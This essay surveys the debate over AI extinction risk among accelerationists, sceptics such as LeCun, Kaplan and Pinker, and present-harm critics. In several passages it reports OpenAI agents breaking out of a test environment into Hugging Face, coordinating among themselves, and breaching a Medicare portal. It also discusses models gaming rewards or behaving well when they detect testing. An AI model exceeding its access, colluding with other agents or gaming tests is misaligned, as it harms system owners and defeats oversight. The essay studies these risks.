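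Jezos and bayeslord start from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter with energy flowing through it tends to settle into arrangements that capture more of that energy and turn it into waste heat. Living things are good at this, and copying themselves makes them better at it. Intelligence helps them find more resources, and companies and states compete for resources in the same way on a larger scale. They see capitalism as a kind of intelligence that moves resources to whatever makes civilisation grow. They conclude that the universe favours bigger and smarter civilisations, and that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

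Even if the physics is right, the conclusion does not follow, because what nature tends to do is not necessarily good. A reader made this point beneath the post with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants the nitrogen in her body back. Thermodynamics can also predict the direction of a process without settling how fast it ought to run. Speeding up a chemical reaction that releases energy, for example, can cause an explosion.

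The theory makes it hard to explain what would be wrong if machines replaced humanity and kept expanding, which would trouble most people who want faster AI. Its founders have "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and Verdon calls himself a post-humanist who expects intelligence to move into machines in order to reach the stars. Andreessen, by contrast, calls the union of technology and markets perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is". He discussed the thermodynamic roots of e/acc in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), but his own case rests on medicine, wages and national strength. Nearly every other prominent accelerationist argues from the same benefits, and they don't need the physics because voters and customers already want those things.

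In their notes, Jezos and bayeslord also make an argument that does not depend on thermodynamics. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. They infer that a society should let many people try many things, since regulators work from crude models of a system too complicated to steer. Andreessen reaches the same conclusion from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can gather what buyers and sellers know. This is a good argument about most products, because when a bad phone company goes bankrupt, its customers go elsewhere. But selection improves a population by eliminating failures, which only helps if a failure leaves survivors.

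### What a year's delay costs

Andreessen writes that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is a form of murder. The preventable causes of death he mentions include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) asked whether anyone was calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Soares, for one, would let specialised medical AI continue. Accelerationists can answer that the general models people want to slow down are also the ones most likely to transform medicine, and that a superintelligence might do in a few years what narrower tools would do in fifty.

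About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, so a year's delay leads to 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. The delay would therefore save as many lives as it loses, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of extinction by 6 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.07 percentage points. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

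| Deaths AI would prevent in the year | Whose lives count | Lives the delay costs | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | People alive now | 6 million | 0.07 percentage points |
| All | People alive now | 60 million | 0.73 percentage points |
| A tenth | People alive now and 82 billion in future | 6 million | 0.007 percentage points |

This calculation depends on how much the delay changes p(doom), not on how high p(doom) is. Someone who puts the risk at only 1% should still favour the delay if they think a year of safety work would remove a tenth of that risk, because 0.1 percentage points is more than 0.07. But if they put the risk at 50% and think a delay would achieve nothing, they should oppose it, because the 6 million people would die for no gain. A delay that raised the risk, say by handing the lead to a more reckless developer, would do even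 more harm.

Counting future generations strengthens the case for delay. The 82 billion in the last row is an arbitrary figure, ten times the present population, and it cuts the break-even point to less than a tenth of what it was. Anybody who expects humanity to last a million years will accept long delays for tiny reductions in risk, provided the delays do reduce it.

### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build advanced AI to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes. He thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is wrong, because a person who declines to play is safe.

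In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence stops ageing and gives everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which raises the average to about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%. The result depends heavily on stopping ageing. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom does not recommend taking a 97% risk. Above that threshold the launch would lower average life expectancy, but people may reject a risk well below it, since few would accept a coin toss between a doubled lifespan and immediate death.

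Launching after a delay is also an option. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk during the delay, while people continue to die. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, his formula gives a best delay of a little over nine years, by which time the risk is about 19%. At the same rate of progress, the best delay is about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and there should be no delay if it starts at 5%. Slow progress also favours an early launch. If the risk starts at 50% but falls by only a hundredth of its current level each year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths.

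Bostrom's assumption about death rates tilts these results towards haste. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he gives everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. Among 8.2 billion people, that would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number, because most people die late in life. With the actual death rate, the same formula would give a longer wait, until the risk fell to about 6% instead of 19%, although this threshold would rise again as today's population aged. His later models add a preference for benefits that come sooner, a dislike of gambles and a better quality of life after success, which variously lengthen or shorten the wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens it, since the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the least time left.

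A more basic objection is that Bostrom counts only people who already exist. He points out that his own earlier work showed that even very long delays can be right if unborn generations matter and the delays make extinction less likely. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum GreaterWrong, a critic argued that societies should not decide on such a narrow basis. The reply was that governments normally use a narrower one, since voters care little about distant millennia and not much about foreigners. That describes governments accurately, but it does not show that they are right. Counting the unborn does not always favour waiting, either. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger of launching AI against the other catastrophes that might strike in the meantime, and was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent came out as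 a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who valued their own survival would accept a higher risk.

Another commenter feared that readers would remember the surgery analogy and forget the assumptions (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong). Bostrom answered that it was worth working out what one strand of ethics implies, even if nobody should act on that strand alone. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström called the paper accelerationist and said he finds accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He also called Amodei an accelerationist, though others call Amodei a doomer.

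### Wealth and work

The accelerationists' economic case for speed rests on an argument older than AI. Better tools make goods cheaper to produce, so prices fall, customers spend what they save on other things, and new firms hire the people whom old firms let go. Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep about 2% of the value they create and the rest goes to everyone else.

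Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers*, a hostile account, reports that Andreessen said in the spring of 2026 that stories of AI job losses were "all fake" and that a "massive jobs boom" was coming. A month later he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that a bot never gets sick and never files an HR complaint. Employers might give the new jobs to bots for the same reasons. Andreessen answers that if machines did all the work, prices would fall almost to zero and a small income would buy nearly anything. People would still need a source of income, but he rejects a universal basic income because he says it would turn them into "zoo animals".

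Wealth is also a weaker reason for speed than medicine. A year's delay mostly means that people get rich a year later, but those who die during that year miss the benefits altogether.

### Earlier fears

Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet all set off panics and all turned out well. He particularly regrets the decline of nuclear power, which he blames in the manifesto on the Precautionary Principle, the rule that people should hold back a new technology until they know it is safe. He adds that the same rule would have stopped almost all progress since the discovery of fire.

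Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, updated the list at a conference in September 2026. According to *黄仁勋发声* (龙, 2026), a Chinese report of the event, he recalled predictions that AI would replace radiologists within five years, whereas hospitals now need more of them than ever. He also recalled claims that the language models GPT-2 and Llama 3 were too dangerous to release. He counted as false the prediction that AI would write 90% of code within six to twelve months. This example is weaker, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the forecast looks premature.

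The record of past panics is good evidence about ordinary harms but much weaker evidence about extinction, because any species able to examine its record must have survived its technologies so far. Andreessen grants that a panic can form around a real problem. In his nuclear example, governments may well have been too strict with power stations, but few accelerationists would have wanted looser controls on bomb material.

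### Who would control a slower AI

Accelerationists also think that restrictions would put AI in too few hands. Andreessen argues that AI consists of mathematics and code, which anyone can learn from free courses, so a government could stop it only by watching every computer, and that would leave no free society to protect. Bostrom, who takes the danger of AI seriously, has a similar worry. He thinks a national pause that exempted the military would move the work out of public view and make it easier for a small group to seize power, and a worldwide pause might need an enforcement apparatus that could turn totalitarian.

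A milder form of the argument is the charge of regulatory capture, that firms bend the rules to protect themselves. When Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a slower pace in September 2026, Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supported independent testing but opposed any limits that the leading laboratories negotiated among themselves. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026).

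Many accelerationists therefore favour open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. A hospital or a small country with its own copy does not depend on a company's permission, and no government can switch off every copy. According to Kiến Thức's *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ*, Huang adds that open models make national borders hard to draw, because developers anywhere can download and build on them.

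The same features make an open model impossible to recall. Users can also strip out its safeguards. George Kurtz, who heads the security company CrowdStrike, told CNBC that some open-weight models were already capable of dangerous behaviour. Andreessen replies that the capabilities that make AI dangerous in the wrong hands also make it useful for defence against hackers and biological attacks. That is plausible for computer security, where a program that finds a flaw can help to fix it, but less so for biology, where a virus might spread long before anyone could make enough vaccine. Open weights also spread power less widely than they seem to, because only organisations with huge numbers of chips can train leading models, and they can stop publishing the weights at any time.

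### The race with China

Andreessen thinks the greatest risk of AI is that China will dominate it. He wrote in 2023 that the Chinese government sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to export that model. He argued that the United States and its allies should therefore push ahead as hard as they can, as Ronald Reagan did against the Soviet Union. Donald Trump made the same point in September 2026, when he rejected a slowdown and said that whoever wins in AI wins (ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*).

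The investor Gene Munster described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. He concluded that companies would slow down at most from 200 miles an hour to 195. The analogy supports his forecast, but it doesn't show that racing is good. Players in a prisoner's dilemma avoid the worse outcome by making agreements they can check.

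Public statements don't make clear whether China would agree to a slowdown. Ynet reports that Trump warned a slowdown would help China, while the Chinese newspaper Global Times dismissed Amodei's proposal as a Cold War tactic for holding China back. Bostrom thinks a limited deal may still be possible if the two countries are equally advanced in AI when dangerous systems are about to appear. Both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors could confirm that the biggest data centres were idle. He also warns that countries might cheat on an international pause by moving the work into secret programmes, or that accusations of cheating might lead to conflict.

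The race argument is strongest as an objection to one country slowing down alone, and it assumes that the winner could control what it had built, which MIRI denies. Huang hardly relies on the race. He told CBS that the industry should go as fast as it can "irrespective of anyone else" (The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end* (2026)). He also objects to American bans on selling chips to China, which fits poorly with the view that beating China matters most.

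### Fast, but how close to the end?

Some accelerationists would slow down late in development. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should hurry until AGI exists, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. Researchers learn most about safety when they can study the actual system, so a month's pause at that stage is more useful than a month's pause now. An early pause might use up public patience, and if chips and algorithms kept improving meanwhile, ending it could bring a sudden and more dangerous leap. The plan depends on someone recognising when to pause and having enough of a lead to do so. Bostrom puts the leading company's advantage at a few months.

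*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues for pacing the most advanced work in order to speed AI up, under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This makes sense even for someone indifferent to extinction, because a serious accident could lead governments to stop the technology for years.

Huang has moved in the other direction. In August 2026 he said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). The following month he put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero and said that existing laws on liability and computer intrusion were enough (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). Nvidia's sales depend on how fast others build AI, but he said that its value also depends on safe products. He still wants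 companies to test models thoroughly before release, but he is relaxed about AI improving itself inside the laboratory until then. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test, so a check at release would have come too late to stop them.

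## The sceptics' case that the danger is overstated

Someone can doubt that AI will kill everyone without wanting companies to build it faster. Marc Andreessen, a boomer by any definition, doubts the danger and wants faster development. The psychologist Steven Pinker also doubts that AI will cause extinction, but he wants independent oversight of it. Sceptics also disagree about how capable the technology is. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in the field, thinks AI may already have reached something like AGI, but he worries about extinction by AI roughly as much as about an alien invasion.

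### Yann LeCun on drives, gradual progress and defence

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but he disagrees with both about the risk that AI will cause human extinction. In a 2019 article for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people expect an intelligent machine to want power because they assume it would be like them. Human ancestors lived in groups where high rank brought food and mates, so natural selection favoured ambition as well as intelligence. A machine, with no such ancestors, has the goals that engineers give it, and LeCun sees no reason for them to include a wish to rule.

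Pessimists answer that a machine needs no lust for power, because almost any goal makes survival and resources useful. Readers discussing *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* on the Alignment Forum complained that Pinker, who mocks the idea of a tool with an "alpha-male lust for domination", had argued about AI for years without showing that he knew this point. LeCun responds more specifically by proposing systems that predict the results of their possible actions and reject any plan that breaks limits set by their designers. A coffee-fetching robot of this kind would let people switch it off, because its limits would take priority over fetching the coffee.

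That may be a good design, but companies produce today's leading models by training them, and nobody can write a limit into the weights the way an engineer writes a line of code. LeCun thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, so his confidence that engineers will choose a machine's drives applies best to the machines he hopes will replace them.

LeCun also expects progress to be gradual. He compares AI with the jet engine, which engineers made reliable over decades of building, testing and repair. On this view, no laboratory will suddenly switch on a superintelligence, and people will have many weaker systems to learn from first. In a public debate against Bengio he said, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it" (*Can Humanity Survive AI*). This requires the builders to recognise the danger in time and all of them to stop. A company that expects a rival to continue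 has a reason to continue too, even if it sees the danger.

Gradual progress may also give less warning than LeCun hopes. He has often argued that nobody should worry about machines that surpass people until machines reach the level of a cat. But AI's abilities have not developed in that order. Language models wrote essays and proved theorems while robots still struggled with housework that a child can do. This supports LeCun's view that present models lack much of what animals know about the physical world. It also means that a system could become dangerously capable at computer intrusion or biology before it knew as much about the physical world as a cat does.

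LeCun told Time magazine in 2024 that good AI systems would take down bad ones, much as police deal with criminals. This argument is fairly strong when the attacker is a criminal gang, which will usually have fewer chips than the companies and governments it attacks. It is weaker if the defenders' own systems are the problem. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, many agents from the same company worked together, and none of them tried to stop the others.

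### Jerry Kaplan and the rogue agents

Jerry Kaplan received his doctorate in 1979, founded several technology companies and now teaches at Stanford. He called the public argument about AI a "clown show" in an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. He said the idea that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity is "complete and absolute nonsense". He does think AI has dangers. He compares a chatbot to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and thinks agents are different because they can take actions on computers. He wants people to work on near-term risks, such as weak computer security and the question of who pays when a product does harm.

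Kaplan does not accept the break-in as evidence that AI could cause human extinction. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk gave him a worrying account of the incident, in which the agents had escaped from a closed test environment, searched the internet for help with the test and coordinated with one another. Kaplan wanted to separate the question of what such incidents are from the question of whether AI might wipe out humanity. He would not rule out extinction absolutely, but he said that people fear it mainly because of science fiction, and he compared it to the possibility that aliens will land tomorrow, which nobody spends much time worrying about. He gave biological warfare and possibly nuclear war as examples of real existential risks.

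He is right to separate the questions. An agent that breaks into a computer to do well on a test has not shown that it wants to kill anyone, let alone that it could kill everyone. But the incident is evidence for one step in the pessimists' argument, that training can produce systems that do things their makers don't want.

The alien comparison is less convincing. People can do little about whether aliens arrive, but several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence. A fear can also be well founded even if novelists had it first. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in 1914, three decades before anyone built one. Kaplan's own list also undermines his distinction, since many pessimists think a biological attack is one of the most likely ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. Their argument doesn't depend on a machine coming alive or resenting its treatment.

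Other sceptics go further and blame the fear of extinction for making ordinary dangers worse. After an OpenAI agent breached a web portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, argued that the real threat was mundane and that the laboratories' fixation on a coming "machine god" was aggravating it. This could be true, since attention is limited. Yet a company that really expected its agents to escape would have more reason than most to invest in security. Poor security might equally be due to haste, or to a company not believing its own warnings.

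### Pinker and Alexander exchange letters

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate, writing on X that he was tired of hearing Pinker call people like him paranoid and preposterous. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that formal debates reduce a complicated subject to two sides and reward the sharpest put-down. He praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity and said they agreed on almost everything, but he stood by his claim that most doomer scenarios are preposterous, including the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips.

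Alexander soon replied with a letter that answered Pinker's arguments in order and then attacked his conduct. On 23 November, Pinker responded with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), an essay that takes most of an hour to read.

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Pinker's first argument is that the doomer scenarios rest on a crude idea of intelligence as an amount of power, rising from animals to dull people, to clever people, to an AI that knows everything. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that even a very good one can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

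Pinker had made the point before, in an email exchange that Hanania published as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. The exchange followed an article by Hanania on diminishing returns to intelligence. Noughts and crosses shows what diminishing returns can mean. A competent adult can always force a draw, so a superintelligence would do no better against her than another competent adult would. If enough real problems resemble noughts and crosses, being vastly cleverer than people brings only a modest advantage. Hanania also suggested that people overlook this because years of bad objections to IQ tests may have led the tests' defenders to imagine intelligence as a single scale on which every animal and machine has a place.

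Alexander thinks his case doesn't need anything so ambitious. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and he expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6. If that continues, AI will eventually surpass people. Improvement must level off at some point, but he knows of no good reason why it would stop just short of the human level.

Alexander also argues that intelligence behaves more like a single quantity than Pinker allows. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise with a common factor called *g*. He cites studies that found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on a typical benchmark, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.9 between a model's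 general score and its score on a particular test. Models that are better at translation are usually also better at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in each.

These figures show that models can be ranked, but not why the ranking holds. Newer models usually have more computing power, more data and better training than older ones, so separate abilities could improve together even if no general ability underlies them. A common factor measured among existing models also doesn't show how far the scale extends. Alexander's forecast rests more on the models' continued improvement than on the statistics of *g*.

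Alexander's best reply to the conceptual objection, that intelligence is not one quantity, draws on a parody by Garfinkel and colleagues. *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* (2017) argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size is not one quantity. Some people are tall and thin, others are short and fat, and a snake can be many feet long but only inches high. Yet a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. Alexander concludes that a word can be vague in close cases and clear in extreme ones, and that "more intelligent" will be clear enough once the gap is large.

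The joke rebuts the claim that superintelligence is a meaningless idea, but not Pinker's point about experiments. Alexander mentions that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A mathematician can settle such a question without a laboratory, but a new drug has to be tested in cells, then animals, then people, and some of those steps take years however clever the researcher is. Pessimists reply that better planning would reduce the number of experiments, which is plausible, but neither side knows by how much.

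The dispute also matters less than it seems to, because AI could be dangerous even if Pinker is right that every intelligent system is good at some things and bad at others. A system that excelled at breaking into computers, designing viruses and persuading people could do enormous harm even if it could not do simple physical tasks. People might be able to stop it by exploiting its weaknesses, but they would have to find the right one in time.

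### Pinker's record of forecasts

Pinker has been sceptical of AI's progress as well as its danger, and Alexander holds this against him. In 2022 they joined a long email discussion about GPT-3 with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and others. Aaronson, in *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling*, recalled that Pinker and Marcus were more struck by the model's blunders, and he and Alexander by its abilities. Marcus had noticed that earlier models could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures and Pinker guessed that they would not, but GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem.

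In 2023 Pinker cited another failure, in which a model could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He doubted that progress would be exponential. According to Alexander, Pinker had been making the same mistake since 2019.

Pinker had conceded part of this before Alexander's letter appeared. The Chinese technology site ITHome, drawing on The Decoder, reported in an article on his open letter that he admitted underestimating how capable language models would become. The concession weakens his authority on what AI will be able to do next, but he could still be right that very capable machines won't kill everyone.

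### Why would a clever machine do something so stupid?

Pinker also objects that the paperclip story confuses intelligence with a desire for dominance, a criticism LeCun shares, and that it assumes a machine which madly pursues a single goal. In his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that such stories are self-refuting. They require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine clever enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand what its makers meant. He thinks intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals sensibly.

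In his point about the stupid machine, he confuses understanding a wish with sharing it. A child whose parents pay her for every book she reads may choose the thinnest books in the library, even though she knows they want her to love literature. A trained model can be in the same position. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review, in Rand's voice, of the two long pieces, Alexander argues that a machine can acquire goals its builders never intended, because it may learn the wrong general lesson or find a shortcut to its reward. A machine that understands English can still make either mistake.

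Pinker and Amodei both object to the assumption that an AI would pursue a single goal, and this objection is stronger. But a model with mixed inclinations may still have some that conflict with human interests, so the general worry isn't necessarily silly even if the paperclip story is.

Of Pinker's arguments, his trust in the people building AI has held up worst. ITHome reports that he did not expect AI companies to release products as recklessly as they have, and that he finds it ironic that many of the people driving this race came from the community that had warned about the risks. That irony should make pessimists who run AI companies uncomfortable, but the companies' recklessness also removes one of Pinker's own reasons for calm. His 2018 argument depended on people being too sensible to deploy a powerful system without testing it, and LeCun's remark about not building anything dangerous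 depends on the same good sense.

### The plug

Whatever its motives, an AI needs people to make its chips and generate its electricity, so a sceptic can question how it would survive without them. Robbins reports that Pinker regards this dependence as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand control to the machines.

Pinker opens his November essay with a passage from *AI 2027* that already allows for the problem that an AI would need people to run the power stations. In the story, the AI kills no one at first. It appears to be aligned, cures most diseases and ends poverty. It then covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels for about three months, and releases its biological weapons only after that, when it no longer depends on people.

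So AI's dependence on human workers protects people only while it lasts. How long that is depends on how quickly robots could take over mining, chip-making and repairs, and on whether anyone would object while things seemed to be going well. Chip factories are among the most complicated workplaces on earth, and a forecast that robots will take over their whole supply chain in a few years deserves considerable doubt. But sceptics who expect companies to automate all this work within decades are arguing only that the danger is further off, and they should say how people ought to use the extra time.

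### Odds, dates and chains of assumptions

Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI causing human extinction between one in five and one in three, which would make it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The higher figure comes from an essay in which Alexander explained why he was less of a doomer than some others. Robbins reports that Pinker dismisses such estimates as moods stated with false precision, while Alexander defends calculating them.

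Pinker also treats the forecast's date unfairly. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year for the leap in AI's abilities, and in the passage Pinker has just quoted, the killing happens in mid-2030. Yet he observes that the paper called 2027 the most likely year, and that 2027 was about six weeks away. A reader could easily conclude that it predicted everyone would die then. He does acknowledge that the forecasters' median dates were somewhat later.

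Pinker has a more serious objection to the reasoning behind the numbers. In a comment reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused people who fear extinction of starting with a couple of assumptions and adding one dubious step after another. He thought their discussions had lost touch with psychology, evolutionary biology, the history of technology and the way real AI works. Each uncertain step does make an argument's conclusion less likely, but MIRI replies that many routes lead to disaster.

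The pessimists' position can be hard to test when they respond to a rebuttal of one route to catastrophe only by saying that there are others. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that there is no standard argument to answer and no single text that the whole AI safety community accepts. The three work at Mechanize, a company whose critics say it will help destroy the world, so they have a stake in the matter. But their complaint is fair when pessimists respond in this way. One reader of the essay objected that it is unreasonable to insist on empirical evidence alone, which is also fair, since nobody could observe human extinction and then update a forecast.

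Sceptics also need to estimate the probability of extinction, even if they prefer not to state it. Kaplan's comparison with an alien landing implies a low estimate. In a population of 8.2 billion, a 0.1% chance of extinction means 8.2 million expected deaths. To dismiss the danger entirely, a sceptic has to argue that the probability is far below 0.1%, and finding weak steps in someone else's argument rarely justifies that much confidence.

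### AI safety and AI doom

Pinker distinguishes AI safety from AI doom in the subtitle of his November essay. He takes seriously dangers such as bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that operate without restraint. According to ITHome, he thinks apocalyptic stories do nothing to reduce these dangers. He favours careful safety engineering backed by independent oversight, accountability and human control.

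A sceptic can consistently want regulation, because governments already regulate dangers far smaller than human extinction, such as unsafe medicines and faulty aircraft. Robbins finds that Pinker and Alexander both consider AI dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose banning it. Pinker's safeguards include making companies liable for the harm they cause. Alexander wants limits on computing power and an international agreement to slow development. He would, however, accept a permanent ban on minds smarter than people if alignment research fails.

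Their disagreement about extinction still affects which rules they can rely on. Liability works after the harm, when a victim sues, a court awards damages, and the company becomes more careful. This suits a case like a breached health portal well, but it can't address a disaster that kills everyone who could sue, so pessimists want governments to act before a company trains the system.

Pinker's charge that doomerism is counterproductive would be strongest if the two kinds of danger competed for the same money and attention, but the same measures often address both. An outside laboratory that checks whether a model can help make a virus is useful whether the threat is a terrorist or the model itself, and Amodei asks for much the same tests as a sceptic in Pinker's position might. If a very capable system passed all of these tests, a sceptic could reasonably let the company release it, whereas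 MIRI would suspect that it had behaved well because it had detected that it was being tested.

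## Critics who reject both camps

Sceptics such as Pinker argue with the pessimists about whether AI could wipe out humanity. Another group thinks the argument itself does damage, because talk of extinction and utopia flatters the companies that build AI and draws attention away from the people AI already harms. The best-known of these present-harm critics include the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the philosopher Émile Torres, the linguist Emily Bender and the journalist Karen Hao. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject both camps because they expect AI to change the world a great deal, but gradually, as electricity did.

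### One belief in common

In *Casting new light on the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*, Helfrich wrote in November 2023 that both camps believe AGI is about to arrive. She thought it was nowhere near. She wanted regulators to concentrate on the psychological harm to gig workers who clean up what models produce, and on the models' biases, water use and carbon emissions. Doctorow (2023), in *The real AI fight*, was harsher, describing effective accelerationists and effective altruists as in "vigorous agreement about something genuinely stupid".

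Hao calls the pursuit of AGI "faith-based" in a Scientific American interview, *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. In Kenya she met workers whom OpenAI had contracted to help build a filter for its models. They had to read some of the worst material on the internet and similar text generated by OpenAI's models, and many suffered the same kinds of trauma as social media moderators. Winnie, who rated chatbot answers for another contractor, had waited months for a task. When tasks came, she would work 22 hours straight to feed her children. Hao also worries about electricity use. Sam Altman has said he wants 250 gigawatts of data centres for OpenAI by 2033, about 45 times New York City's average power use.

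Companies can profit from frightening people, too. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists several ways. A technology that might end the world sounds powerful, which helps with publicity and investment. Regulators ask the executives who understand the technology for advice. A company can also call for rules on a future superintelligence that wouldn't cover the products it sells now.

The two camps have less in common than Helfrich suggests. Many pessimists do think AGI is close, but MIRI's case for a ban depends on whether anyone can control a superintelligence, and it would still apply if superintelligence were thirty years away. Even where the camps do share a premise, that doesn't make the premise false.

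### TESCREAL

Gebru and Torres have a theory of where the shared belief came from. Torres explained it in June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and the two published an academic paper on it the following year. They trace the race to build AGI to seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL (pronounced "tess-cree-all"):

- **Transhumanism** aims to re-engineer human beings, for example so that they live indefinitely.
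- **Extropianism** was the first organised form of transhumanism, around 1990, and is now mostly defunct.
- **Singularitarianism** is the expectation that technology will soon advance faster than people can comprehend, perhaps because AI improves itself.
- **Cosmism** looks forward to people merging with machines and spreading through the universe.
- **Rationalism** here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong and tries to reason better.
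- **Effective altruism**, in Torres's account, is what happened when Rationalists turned to ethics.
- **Longtermism** holds that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Torres argues that all seven TESCREAL ideologies share a vision in which trillions of people, many of them digital, live among the stars, and superintelligence is the quickest way to get there. Accelerationists expect superintelligence to bring about that future, while doomers fear it will destroy any chance of it. Marc Andreessen willingly called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while.

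Gebru and Torres's paper traces the bundle back to eugenics, according to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The first eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres see a second wave from the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvement within one generation. The waves are linked partly by people such as Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres also point to a preoccupation with IQ and to racist remarks by leading figures. Torres found an old email in which Bostrom claimed that Black people were less intelligent, and complains that Bostrom apologised for a slur in it without withdrawing the claim.

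*The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, concludes that the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the movement harms marginalised groups and uses the language of safety to evade accountability. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on this and argues that the humanity AI safety sets out to save does not really include Black people.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. A drug company can test a medicine against the disease it is meant to treat, but nobody can design an equivalent test for a system that is meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore consider such systems inherently unsafe and want engineers to build AI for well-defined jobs. Hao also prefers specialised AI, and her model of good AI is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Soares would let specialised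 AI continue as well, so he and Gebru object to many of the same projects.

### Is it one ideology?

The fullest reply to Torres is Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would likewise notice how much the two parties agreed on, such as voting and the right to criticise rulers. An outsider to Silicon Valley may need someone to point out its shared assumptions.

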